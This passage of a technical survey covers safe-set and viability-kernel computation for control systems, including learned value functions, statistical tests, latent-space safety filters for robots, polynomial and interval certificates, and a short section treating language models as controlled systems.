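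With only the first term, the network could mark every state as unsafe, and it did so in a test. The second term prevents this by requiring at least one of the two inequalities to be nearly an equality at each point. The third penalizes values of r far below −ε.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution with margin ε lies between V − εs and V. In the running example with a horizon of 1, their usual margin of 0.02 only moves the edge from 0.684 to 0.677. A one-sided condition also suits smooth networks better. For the square post, a smooth function can satisfy it by marking a thin strip of safe states straight ahead of the post as unsafe.

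They prove that if r ≤ −ε for the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε, then r ≤ 0 for the true dynamics. The tolerated velocity error is ε divided by the slope of V_θ, so it is smaller where V_θ is steeper. In the running example, ε = 0.02 allows a velocity error of up to 0.007 for a horizon of 1 but only 0.001 for a horizon of 3. In simulations of the two-aircraft problem, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than modelled. The collision rate stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached roughly ε.

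On Air3D, ConDR marked 0.09% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22% for DeepReach and 2.66% for MADR, which extends DeepReach with simulated labels. On Air6D, the same problem in six variables, the rates were 0.06%, 1.23% and 1.96%. The nine-variable vehicles and the 13-variable quadrotor have no reference solutions, so only collision rates are available for them. The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended in a collision when each network served as a safety filter.

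| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 17.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 21.5 | 4.0 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Air6D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 14.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 16.0 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Air3D, unverified starts | 26.5 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Air6D, unverified starts | 18.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
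| Three vehicles, 9 variables, unverified starts | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, unverified starts | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test. Some collisions from unverified starting states may have been unavoidable, but the 7.8% on Air6D began in states known to be safe. Since ConDR marked almost no unsafe states as safe there, these collisions probably come from the controls, which depend on the slopes of V_θ and can be wrong even when the set is nearly correct.

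Part of ConDR's advantage could come simply from being more cautious. To check this, Givens and colleagues shifted each network's level until at most 1% of unsafe states counted as safe. ConDR's unsafe set was then 2% smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D, but slightly larger on Air6D. In the collision tests on Air3D, the other networks needed 60% to 80% more interventions to match ConDR's zero collisions.

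### What 99% leaves out

If r exceeds zero by at most δ everywhere, shifting the level by δT restores the guarantee. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 random pairs of a state and a time. They sort the violations in ascending order and set δ to the 198,137th. With 99.9% confidence, the violation is at most δ on 99% of the distribution from which they drew the pairs. The horizon T is 1, so the shift equals δ.

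| System | δ for ConDR | Unsafe share of space after the shift | Same for DeepReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 0.004 | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Air6D | 0.033 | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Three vehicles | 0.054 | 24.7% | 37.9% |
| Quadrotor | 0.158 | 7.1% | 12.4% |

Givens and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted set is not a formal certificate, because the theorem requires the bound everywhere, not on just 99% of the space. In the running example with c = 0.5 and n = 7, the kernel fills 0.8% of K, so the bound could fail at every safe state and still hold on 99% of K. Of 200,000 random states, about 1,560 would fall in the kernel, and the ranking allows 1,863 violations larger than δ. On the quadrotor, where most states are safe, 1% of the space is about a seventh the size of the shifted unsafe set.

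The exceptions can also cause errors far from where they occur. In one dimension, let V_θ be the smaller of l and 0.005, except just before T, when it rises quickly to l. For |x| < 0.995 this function is flat, so r = 0, and the quick change near T only makes r negative. The inequality fails only in the two strips where |x| is between 0.995 and 1, which make up 0.5% of K. About 1,000 of the 200,000 samples would fall there, so the estimated δ would be zero. Yet the function marks all of K's interior as safe, when almost half of it is unsafe for a horizon of 3. A trajectory from 0.6 has to cross one of the strips to leave K, and the guarantee fails if the inequality fails anywhere on its path.

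Lin and Bansal's test would expose this function at once, because it simulates whole trajectories from states in the claimed set. But when safe states are rare, finding enough of them takes many draws. If S is the kernel of the running example and the program draws from K, collecting 368,000 states in S takes about 3 billion draws for n = 13 and 390 billion for n = 20.

Even a bound on the unsafe share of S can permit a large unsafe region. If S is a 13-dimensional cube and 0.01% of its volume may be unsafe, the unsafe part could be a smaller cube 49% as wide as S. An error spread evenly around the edge would be much easier to detect, because more than 0.01% of the volume would be unsafe if S extended beyond the kernel by only one part in 100,000 on every side.

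### Sampling near the boundary

One way to find concentrated errors is to take samples where the system is operating. *From Global to Local*, by Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), combines a rough test of the whole region with local tests during use. Its safe set contains the states from which a system can reach a target without violating its limits. The number of samples comes from the formula

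N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities to estimate. With p = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives about 158.

For the global test, the program simulates pairs of nearby starting states under the same controls and records how far apart they move at each time step. It then reduces the safety and target margins to allow for this spread. States that still have positive margins form the certified region.

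When the system is outside this region, the program finds the nearest point on the region's boundary and draws 158 states from a ball around that point. If the simulated trajectory from any of these states fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that state and draws a new sample. It stops when every trajectory in a sample succeeds. The learned controller is used inside the certified region and the ball, and a model-based planner is used elsewhere.

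Smith and colleagues tested the method on a 12-variable race between two drones, where it succeeded more often than the alternatives they tried. The guarantee is much weaker than Lin and Bansal's, since up to 10% of the sampled distribution may fail. It also applies only to the distributions used for testing, and Smith and colleagues point out that the states a drone actually visits may be distributed differently.

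The global test also estimates a separate spread for each of about 30 time steps, and the certificate can be wrong if any one of these estimates is too small. With d = 30, the formula requires about 740 samples instead of 158. A full decision took 126 milliseconds on average, which is longer than the drone's 100-millisecond control step.

### Repairing the set while in use

A program can also correct a learned function instead of only testing it. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) starts a grid solver from the learned function. In its faster method, HJ-Patch, each update replaces V with V + h·min{0, H}, where h is the time step, at grid points near the edge of the set. The solver skips points where V has stopped falling unless a neighbour changes. Since V can only decrease, no update adds a false-safe state. In theory, the updates converge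 to the largest controlled invariant set inside the learned one, although the computation still has grid errors.

In the running example, suppose a network has learned the edge as 0.55 instead of 0.5. After simulated time s, the repaired edge is at 0.5 + 0.05e⁻ˢ, so it reaches 0.501 after 3.9 units of simulated time. Starting from all of K would take 6.2 units. With a time step of 0.1, the repair needs 39 updates, which take 13 to 39 seconds at the one to three updates per second that Tonkens and colleagues report. During that time, the filter may still treat some unsafe states as safe.

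HJ-Patch cannot recover safe states that the network left out. RefineCBF is slower, but it updates the whole grid and can also enlarge the set. Tonkens and colleagues tested both on a simulated four-variable ground robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. On an ordinary processor, HJ-Patch avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs, and a communication delay may explain the failure. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to keep up. Combining the obstacles' separate safe sets led to collisions, as did solving the problem from scratch after each discovery.

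Local updates reduce the computing time, but the program still stores V on a full grid, which rules out systems as large as the 13-variable quadrotor.

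## Robots and language models whose dynamics are known only from data

Every method described so far starts from known equations of motion. Nobody can write such equations for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, or a formula for the states in which nothing has spilled. In such cases, a program has to estimate the successors of each state from recorded data, and often the constraint set K as well.

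### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the limits

In the running example, suppose the true c is 0.5 but the program overestimates it by 10% from the data. The computed kernel is then [−0.55, 0.55], and every state in it more than 0.5 from zero is false-safe. With 13 independent copies of the system, 71% of the computed kernel's volume is false-safe, and with 20 copies, 85% is.

If the dynamics are right but the learned K extends to 1.1 instead of 1, the infinite-horizon kernel doesn't change, because the drift eventually carries every state beyond 0.5 past both 1 and 1.1. But in the braking car example, if the program places the wall a metre too far away, the edge of the kernel is also off by a metre.

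If the proofs and simulation tests of the previous section rely on the same learned model, they show only that the computed set is right for that model, so they cannot reveal either error.

### Discounted reachability learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates from experience, can find a value function from transitions alone. Over an infinite horizon, the dynamic programming rule behind the level-set methods becomes

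V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

This equation has false solutions. If the margin l never falls below −10, for instance, the constant function V = −10 satisfies it too.

Jaime Fisac and colleagues removed the ambiguity in 2019 with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

Repeated updates now converge to a single function from any initial guess, as they do with the update rule in Contract2Reach. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits this work with extending Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to high-dimensional state spaces. This discount allows V to be positive, unlike the one in Tabbara and colleagues' formula.

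However, the discount gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 for k steps and then drops to −1, whatever control is applied. The discounted value at the start is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this becomes positive at k = 69, so the state counts as safe although failure is certain after 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds at 15 decisions per second.

The discounted value is never below the true one, because the formula mixes the true minimum with the present margin, which is at least as large. An exact solution therefore gives an outer approximation of the viability kernel. A learned solution also has fitting errors, which can be positive or negative.

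### The viability recursion on recorded transitions

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids the discount by returning to Saint-Pierre's yes-or-no recursion. Its method, MoViL, uses a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and whether a violation occurred. In pass k, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it involved no violation and its next state belongs to the set from pass k − 1, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns how likely the label is to be 1 at each state.

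The labels stay at 0 or 1 however long the horizon is, whereas discounted values can come so close to zero over long horizons that a small fitting error can change their sign.

Saint-Pierre's rule keeps a state if at least one control works. Recordings rarely include every control, so MoViL keeps a state if it estimates that at least 10% of the recorded behaviour there works. During training, examples labelled 1 have 199 times the weight of those labelled 0, so that the network does not miss states where few controls work. A calibration step corrects the estimated probabilities for this weighting.

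As in Saint-Pierre's algorithm, a wrongly deleted state can never return. Its deletion also changes the labels of transitions leading to it from 1 to 0, which can cause further wrong deletions. A wrongly kept state does less lasting damage, since a later pass can still remove it. MoViL therefore protects a recorded state from deletion if the next k steps in the data are free of violations. If the dynamics are deterministic, those steps prove that the system can stay in K for k steps from that state.

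Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set lies inside the exact k-step set under two main conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic and continuous.
- Wherever no action leads to a surviving state, the estimated probability is below the 10% threshold.

A further condition prevents the learned set from becoming too small. If the recorded behaviour stays inside a safe region with a probability well above the threshold, the learned set includes that whole region.

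Because the k-step set is an outer approximation of the kernel, the learned set is guaranteed to be an inner approximation only in the limit of infinitely many passes. In the running example with c = 0.5, suppose the recorded actions are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. Under the 10% rule, a positive state then stays in the set only if the control u = −0.8 is strong enough to keep it there. With a time step of 0.1 and exact probabilities, and ignoring the protected states, the edge of the set after k passes is 0.4 + 0.6e^(−0.1k). After 10 passes the edge is at 0.62 and the set still includes false-safe states. After 20 passes it is at 0.48 and the set no longer includes any.

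The rule becomes far stricter as the dimension grows. With n copies, a state at a corner of the current cube needs all n controls to push inward at once. Independent random actions do this with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, about one in 8,000 for n = 13. Lowering the threshold to match would require far more data and far more accurate probabilities. Recordings of a skilled controller would help, because good combinations of actions would be common in them.

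### A three-variable check and 17 tasks

Wang and Zhang checked the learned set on a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, near a round obstacle. MoViL learned from 200,000 recorded transitions. The table compares its errors with those of FISOR, a discounted method that also learns from recordings, and FVI, which needs the equations of motion. Errors are measured against a grid solution.

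| Method | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL's set is accurate but isn't an inner approximation. Its false-safe states could come from the network, from stopping after 20 to 23 passes, or from errors in the grid solution. FISOR's errors are in the opposite direction from those of an exact discounted solution, so they probably come from fitting the data rather than from the discount.

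The other tests cover 17 simulated tasks. Eight involve balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots, and nine involve cars in traffic. A penalty score measures violations such as collisions, and each task allows a score of up to 10 per episode. MoViL stayed within this limit on every task. Its score averaged about 4% of the limit on the eight robot tasks and 3% on the nine driving tasks, the lowest of the seven methods compared. A system that stayed in the viability kernel would have no violations, but MoViL's score was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks.

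These results measure a complete controller, which copies the best recorded behaviour and uses the learned set to check each action. If an action fails the check, the controller picks whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, whether or not it is safe. The tasks have no reference kernels, so the low costs don't show how accurate the learned sets are.

### Staying where the model is reliable

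Another way to use data is to learn the dynamics first and compute a safe set for the learned model. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) shrink K to exclude state–action pairs for which the model's predictions are too uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and comparing their predictions. The resulting kernel contains the states from which some policy very probably avoids both failure and uncertain regions over a finite horizon.

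The safety filter allows the actions on one side of a flat boundary and replaces any other action with the nearest allowed one. The robot collects new data with the filter on. These data make the model reliable over a larger region, and the program then computes a less restrictive filter. On a cart balancing a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, this method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods.

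The kernel describes the learned model. As Eisele and colleagues acknowledge, safety in the model implies safety in the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region where it is treated as certain.

### Safe sets from camera images

For a robot with cameras, even the state variables may be unknown. A world model is a network that compresses images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute safe sets in this latent space. They define K with a classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed, then learn a discounted value function from the world model's predictions.

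The first test used a Dubins car, for which a grid solution gives the right answer. The latent state had 544 numbers, although the car has only three state variables. The learned filter wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 safe starting states, its controller avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a controller trained on the true state.

In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. In one recorded failure, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect that they had fallen until step 28.

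The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, and the latent state had 98,304 numbers. A controller trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved only a single sweet. The same filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, so the world model's predictions may have been wrong for them.

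No theorem covers any of these systems. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong, and that nobody has worked out how their errors combine.

### When the world model is wrong

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of excessive permissiveness, the more dangerous error. Their world model's training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain failure region. When they simulated a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

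Like Eisele and colleagues, they treat uncertain predictions as failures, and measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. They set the uncertainty threshold on held-out data so that ordinary transitions rarely exceed it. In a car test where the failure region was missing from the training data, the filter marked about 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased that share to 57%.

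In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Failures fell from 41% with no filter to 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. Runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. The statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a dangerous one.

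Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. Disagreement between the networks stayed low there, and the filters used as baselines let the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest value of V within that radius. In the slippery zone the errors grew, so the filter intervened earlier and the car avoided the obstacle.

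Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, for trajectories that resemble those used for calibration. The bound doesn't cover the slippery surface if the calibration drives took place on a normal one, and it isn't a bound on the number of collisions. The filter's V still comes from a model in which the car moves at normal speed, so even its lowest value within the radius may be too high.

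### When the latent state leaves out the danger

More accurate predictions do not help if the latent state omits something that safety depends on. For example, suppose the system consists of two copies of the running example, and a filter receives only the first coordinate. Two states with the same first coordinate, but second coordinates of 0.1 and −0.1, always get the same control. The difference between their second coordinates starts at 0.2, grows by a factor of eᵗ, and exceeds 2 after 2.3 time units. By then at least one of the states must have left K, although the right controls could have kept either one in K forever.

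In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with colour and thermal cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with only the colour camera.

They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the thermal ones too. Its controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it still could not measure the temperature and often lifted earlier than necessary. The model seems to have learned from this training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, even though it could not determine exactly when to lift.

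In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Without touch sensors, the world model predicted a low risk for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. After Kim and colleagues calibrated the alarm threshold to target a spill rate of about 12%, full bottles spilled in 14% of trials with or without touch sensors. But the filter allowed 60% of harmless movements with an empty bottle when it had touch sensors, compared with 18% when it didn't. Calibration can therefore make up for missing information only by blocking more safe actions.

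Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove conditions under which no safety certificate based on the latent state can exist. In their example, a hidden variable is unstable, does not affect the latent state, and can make the true safety margin fall without limit. A cart balancing a pole has a similar problem if the encoder records only the pole. Two simulated runs had identical latent histories, but the cart left one end of its track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other.

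If the hidden part settles down by itself, the true margin is guaranteed to be at least the latent margin minus D, where D is the most that safety can fall between states with the same latent value. In one worked case, the latent margin is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. This bound must be lowered further to allow for errors in the latent dynamics.

They also estimated these quantities for learned encoders of the cart and pole. The estimated guarantee covered at least some states for 29 of 30 encoders trained to preserve the cart's position, and for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without that requirement. Yet 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in simulation. Good behaviour in tests was therefore poor evidence that a latent state could support a guarantee.

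Labelled recordings are enough to measure the problem in practice. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar latent states and actions into cells. They call an action a hazard if it leads to a collision, either directly or while the backup controller is braking. If a cell contains both safe actions and a hazard, a filter that gives one answer per cell must either reject all of them or accept the hazard.

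Three encoders were compared in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. The deployed filters could give different answers within a single cell, and their thresholds were set to accept about 2% of all hazards.

| Encoder | Latent numbers | Safe actions sharing a cell with a hazard | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 192 | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
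| World model trained with safety labels | 192 | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 20 | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The smallest latent state worked best because its encoder was trained only for safety and kept the block's position. The world model's own latent state contained almost nothing about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The filter built on that state stayed within the 2% limit for missed hazards overall, but it missed a far larger share of the hazards caused by the block.

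The proven 2% limit applies to new hazards that resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. It doesn't cover the planner's proposed actions. The filter's only backup is braking, so it also blocks actions after which steering could prevent a collision but braking could not.

A user may also want to change K after training. *AnySafe* (2025) makes this easy by letting the user supply an image of what to avoid. The failure set then contains the latent states whose similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. It still can't capture a danger that the latent state omits.

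### Language models as controlled systems

The same framework applies to a language model, which writes text one token, or word piece, at a time. The state is the dialogue so far, the control is the choice of the next token, and the user acts as a disturbance or an opponent. The dynamics are known exactly, unlike a robot's, because each token is added to the end of the text. The program has to learn K, the set of acceptable dialogues, usually by training a classifier on labelled examples.

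A grid over token sequences is infeasible, because 50,000 possible tokens give about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. A filter could instead use a hidden activation, one of the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that the model computes while processing the text. This latent state has the same weakness as a robot's. If a harmless dialogue and a harmful one produce the same activation, a filter that uses only the activation cannot distinguish them. In a transformer, the usual type of language model, the next token also depends on stored results from earlier tokens, so one activation does not fully determine what comes next.

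If a filter can end a reply at any moment, and ending it is always acceptable, the viability kernel is all of K, because the filter can keep any acceptable dialogue acceptable by ending the reply. The filter then doesn't need to predict far ahead, and its reliability depends on how well the classifier recognises K.

Prediction matters more when stopping is not enough to prevent harm. The harm in a reply may be recognisable only after the user has read most of it, just as the camera detected the rice only after it had spilled. A model that runs commands on a computer can also leave a task half finished if it is stopped, which can be worse than completing the task or never starting it. The state then has to include the computer, whose response to each command may be known only from data.

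Statistical tests are also harder to apply to language models. A calibrated limit on missed harmful replies assumes that new dialogues resemble the calibration dialogues. Users who look for inputs that the filter misses break that assumption, so the error rate on their dialogues may be far higher than the measured rate.

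## What inner and outer approximations guarantee

If the equations of motion are known, a program can prove that every state inside a computed set is viable, or that every state outside it is not, rather than only measure an error rate. The method determines which of these the program can prove and whether the proof also gives the user a controller.

### Safe inside, doomed outside

A controlled invariant set inside K, together with the controller that keeps the state in it, proves that every state in the set is viable. It doesn't show whether states outside the set are viable. For example, when obstacles were awkwardly placed, the racing planner's inner set was empty, but a simulated car still drove past them.

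An outer approximation guarantees only that failure is unavoidable from the states outside it. If the approximation is empty, no state in K is viable, so the designer has to relax the limits or build a stronger control. Given a fine enough grid, the fully thickened grid algorithm can prove that no state in K is viable for the system x' = 1.1 − x.

An outer approximation of a finite-horizon kernel also contains the infinite-horizon kernel, but an inner approximation guarantees safety only up to that horizon.

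### Containment alone does not give a controller

A set can lie entirely inside the kernel without being controlled invariant. For the braking car, take the states with a distance between 30 and 60 metres and a speed between 15 and 20 metres per second. The car needs at most 25 metres to stop, so all of these states are in the kernel. But while the car stays in this set, the distance shrinks by at least 15 metres every second. Within 2 seconds, the car must either come closer than 30 metres or slow to less than 15 metres per second, and so leave the set. A safety filter designed to keep the car in this set would eventually have no control it could allow, even though the car can brake safely to a halt from every state in the set.

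Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, give an exact test for systems that move in steps. A set is controlled invariant if and only if every state in it has a control that leads back into the set in one step. With one-second steps, the state at 30 metres and 20 metres per second fails, because even full braking leaves the car 14 metres from the wall.

This problem doesn't arise in the running example. For every state in its kernel, some control holds the state still, so every subset of the kernel is controlled invariant. The inner polytope for the heated rod is not guaranteed to be controlled invariant. Its states can stay in K over the horizon, but they may have to leave the polytope to do so.

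The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant subset of K, so an outer approximation that lies in K and is larger than the kernel is never controlled invariant. Li and Liu therefore consider outer approximations unsuitable for building a controller.

### Interval analysis: growing two sets of boxes

Interval analysis computes ranges that are guaranteed to contain every trajectory starting in a whole box of states, even after allowing for the computer's rounding errors, whereas an ordinary simulation follows only one starting state. Monnet and colleagues use these ranges to prove that a box lies entirely inside or entirely outside the viability kernel.

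They begin with small safe sets, or seeds. Around an equilibrium, they look for an ellipse at whose edge some control always pushes the state strictly inward. The system can stay in such an ellipse for ever. The program then repeats two tests on the remaining boxes:

- If a randomly chosen control keeps every trajectory from a box in K and brings it into the certified safe set after a fixed time, the box joins the safe set.
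- If every trajectory from a box, under all controls, is outside K or in a doomed box after that time, the box joins the doomed set.

The program splits any box that passes neither test and tests the pieces. The first test is sound because any state from which the system can safely reach the kernel is itself in the kernel.

In the running example with c = 0.5, let the seed be [−0.35, 0.35] and the fixed time be 0.5. With very small boxes, successive passes move the safe edge out from 0.35 to 0.409, 0.445 and 0.467, and the doomed edge in from 1 to 0.803, 0.684 and 0.612. Both approach 0.5. A box that contains 0.5 never satisfies either test, so the program has to stop splitting boxes at a chosen size.

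Monnet and colleagues tested the method on a car on a hilly track with a cliff at each end. The two state variables are position, from 0 to 12, and speed, from −6 to 6. Finding the seeds took 10 seconds, and classifying boxes down to a size of 0.1 took 1 hour 23 minutes. A uniform grid with that spacing has only 14,400 cells, so the proof takes a lot of computation even in two dimensions.

The inner set also depends on the seeds, since it can contain only states that can reach a seed. For the point rotating in a disc, no seed exists, because the motion would have to carry the seed into a smaller part of itself, and rotation preserves area. The method would therefore certify no state as safe, although the whole disc is viable.

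A similar limitation applies to Li and Liu's interval method for discrete-time systems that switch between finitely many modes. Their outer computation always ends, because it can delete only finitely many boxes, and its result approaches the largest controlled invariant set as the boxes shrink. They guarantee an invariant inner set only if the system has some margin for small errors, which the rotating point lacks.

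### Sums of squares: a polynomial as proof

A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for polynomials of this kind, and Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, use it to compute outer approximations without a grid. They look for a polynomial p and a positive constant β with

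∇p·f(x, u) ≤ βp(x) for every x in K and every control u.

Suppose p is negative at the starting state x₀ and some control keeps the state in K forever. By the inequality, p then stays at or below p(x₀)e^(βt), which tends to minus infinity. This contradicts the fact that p is bounded on K. Every trajectory that starts where p < 0 therefore eventually leaves K, whatever the control, so the set where p ≥ 0 contains the kernel.

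In the running example, p = c² − x² works with β = 1, because

βp − ∇p·f = c² + x² + 2cxu = (x + cu)² + c²(1 − u²).

The first term is a square, and the second is nonnegative when u is between −1 and 1. The set where p ≥ 0 is [−c, c], so this line proves the exact outer bound over an infinite horizon.

For harder systems, the program also needs an objective that keeps the set small. It adds a second polynomial q, which must be at least 0 and at least p + 1 throughout K, and minimises the integral of q. Since q is at least 1 wherever p ≥ 0, the integral is an upper bound on the set's volume. Korda and colleagues prove that the excess volume goes to zero as the degree of the polynomials rises, but they give no convergence rate.

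At a low degree, the outer approximation can be far larger than the kernel. For 20 copies of the running example, the kernel is a cube, and using a separate polynomial c² − xᵢ² for each coordinate gives it exactly. The sum of these polynomials is also a valid p, but it describes a ball that contains the cube. With c = 0.5, the part of this ball inside K fills about a tenth of K, which is roughly 100,000 times the kernel's volume.

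A general polynomial of degree d in n state variables and m controls has C(n + m + d, d) coefficients. At degree 4, that is 495 when n + m = 8 and 135,751 when n + m = 40, as in the 20 copies. At degree 8, it is 377 million when n + m = 40. The amount of computation therefore grows polynomially with n at a fixed degree, but keeping the same accuracy may require a higher degree as n grows.

The largest example in the paper is a double pendulum on a cart, with six state variables and two controls. Computing the outer set at degree 4 took 110 seconds with one solver and 10 with another. Degree 6 took 420 seconds, but the solution was too inaccurate to report. The dynamics contain sines and cosines, which Korda and colleagues replaced with a third-order expansion. At the largest allowed angle, 60 degrees, the expansion of the cosine gives 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the computed set is an outer bound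 for the approximate pendulum but not necessarily for the real one.

### Inner sets from polynomials

The condition for an outer set must hold for every control, which keeps the optimisation convex. For an inner set, each state needs only one control that works, but the optimisation has to find it.

This difficulty does not arise in systems without a control. *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems* (Oustry, Tacchi and Henrion, 2019) requires that p never rises along a trajectory and is at least zero on the edge of K. A trajectory that starts with p < 0 can then never reach the edge, so the set where p < 0 is invariant.

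The inner approximations provably converge in volume if the trajectories that leave K do so in finite time on average. The system x' = x² on [−1, 1] violates this condition, because a trajectory starting at x > 0 leaves after time 1/x − 1, and the average of this time is infinite. No trajectory moves left, so p cannot increase from left to right. Since p must be at least zero at x = 1, it is at least zero everywhere on K. The method can therefore return only the empty set, although half of K is viable.

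Solver precision also matters in practice. On a two-dimensional oscillator in the unit disc, Oustry and colleagues obtained reasonable inner approximations with polynomials of degree 12 and 14, but at low degrees the solver returned a polynomial close to zero that violated several constraints, so the theorem didn't apply. A user who needs a proof has to check the solver's output separately.

*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small invariant set with a known controller, for systems with bounded control. The method searches for a larger set and a polynomial controller that takes every state in the larger set to the small one within a fixed time, without leaving the larger set. The known controller then takes over, so the larger set is controlled invariant and comes with a complete controller.

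The conditions multiply the unknown controller by the slopes of an unknown polynomial, so the problem is not convex. The program improves the controller and the polynomial in turn, and may stop at a local optimum. The examples are a double integrator and a four-variable quadrotor model. In the first, the position must stay below zero. Every state at rest within this limit is safe, but the starting set includes none less than 2.5 units from the limit. The new sets are visibly larger in both examples, but Chun and colleagues report no volumes and leave higher dimensions to future work.

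### Cell bounds that hold at every resolution

The cell bounds that Tabbara, Badr and Sibai tested on Air3D could never certify a state as safe for all time, because of their discount factor. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, by the same three researchers, removes the discount when the only task is to avoid failure. The program still computes a lower and an upper bound on V for each cell, but now repeats the updates until no bound changes. This takes finitely many passes, because without a discount the updates only select from a finite list of numbers.

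A positive lower bound then proves that every state in the cell is safe forever, but only once the full computation is done, because an earlier bound covers only a limited number of steps. The upper bound is useful sooner. If it is zero or less after k passes, every trajectory from the cell fails within k steps.

To prove that a cell is safe, the program needs to find only one control that works, so it can try a finite sample of them. Proving that a cell lies outside the viability kernel requires ruling out every control. The program must then either treat the sampled controls as the only ones or enlarge the set of possible next states to account for those it didn't sample.

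In the running example with c = 0.5, cells 0.1 wide, five evenly spaced controls and a time step of 1, the computation certifies [−0.4, 0.4] as safe and everything beyond 0.6 as doomed. With a time step of 0.2, the safe set is the same, but no cell is certified as doomed. After such a short step, some state in each outer cell could still be in the same cell, so the upper bound never falls to zero. The second result is also correct, but less informative.

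The main test used a car moving at constant speed around a round obstacle, on a grid of 120³ cells. The program certified 973,616 cells as safe and 464,032 as doomed, leaving 17% undecided. It simulated 1,000 steps from one random state in each safe cell, and every run kept the guaranteed margin.

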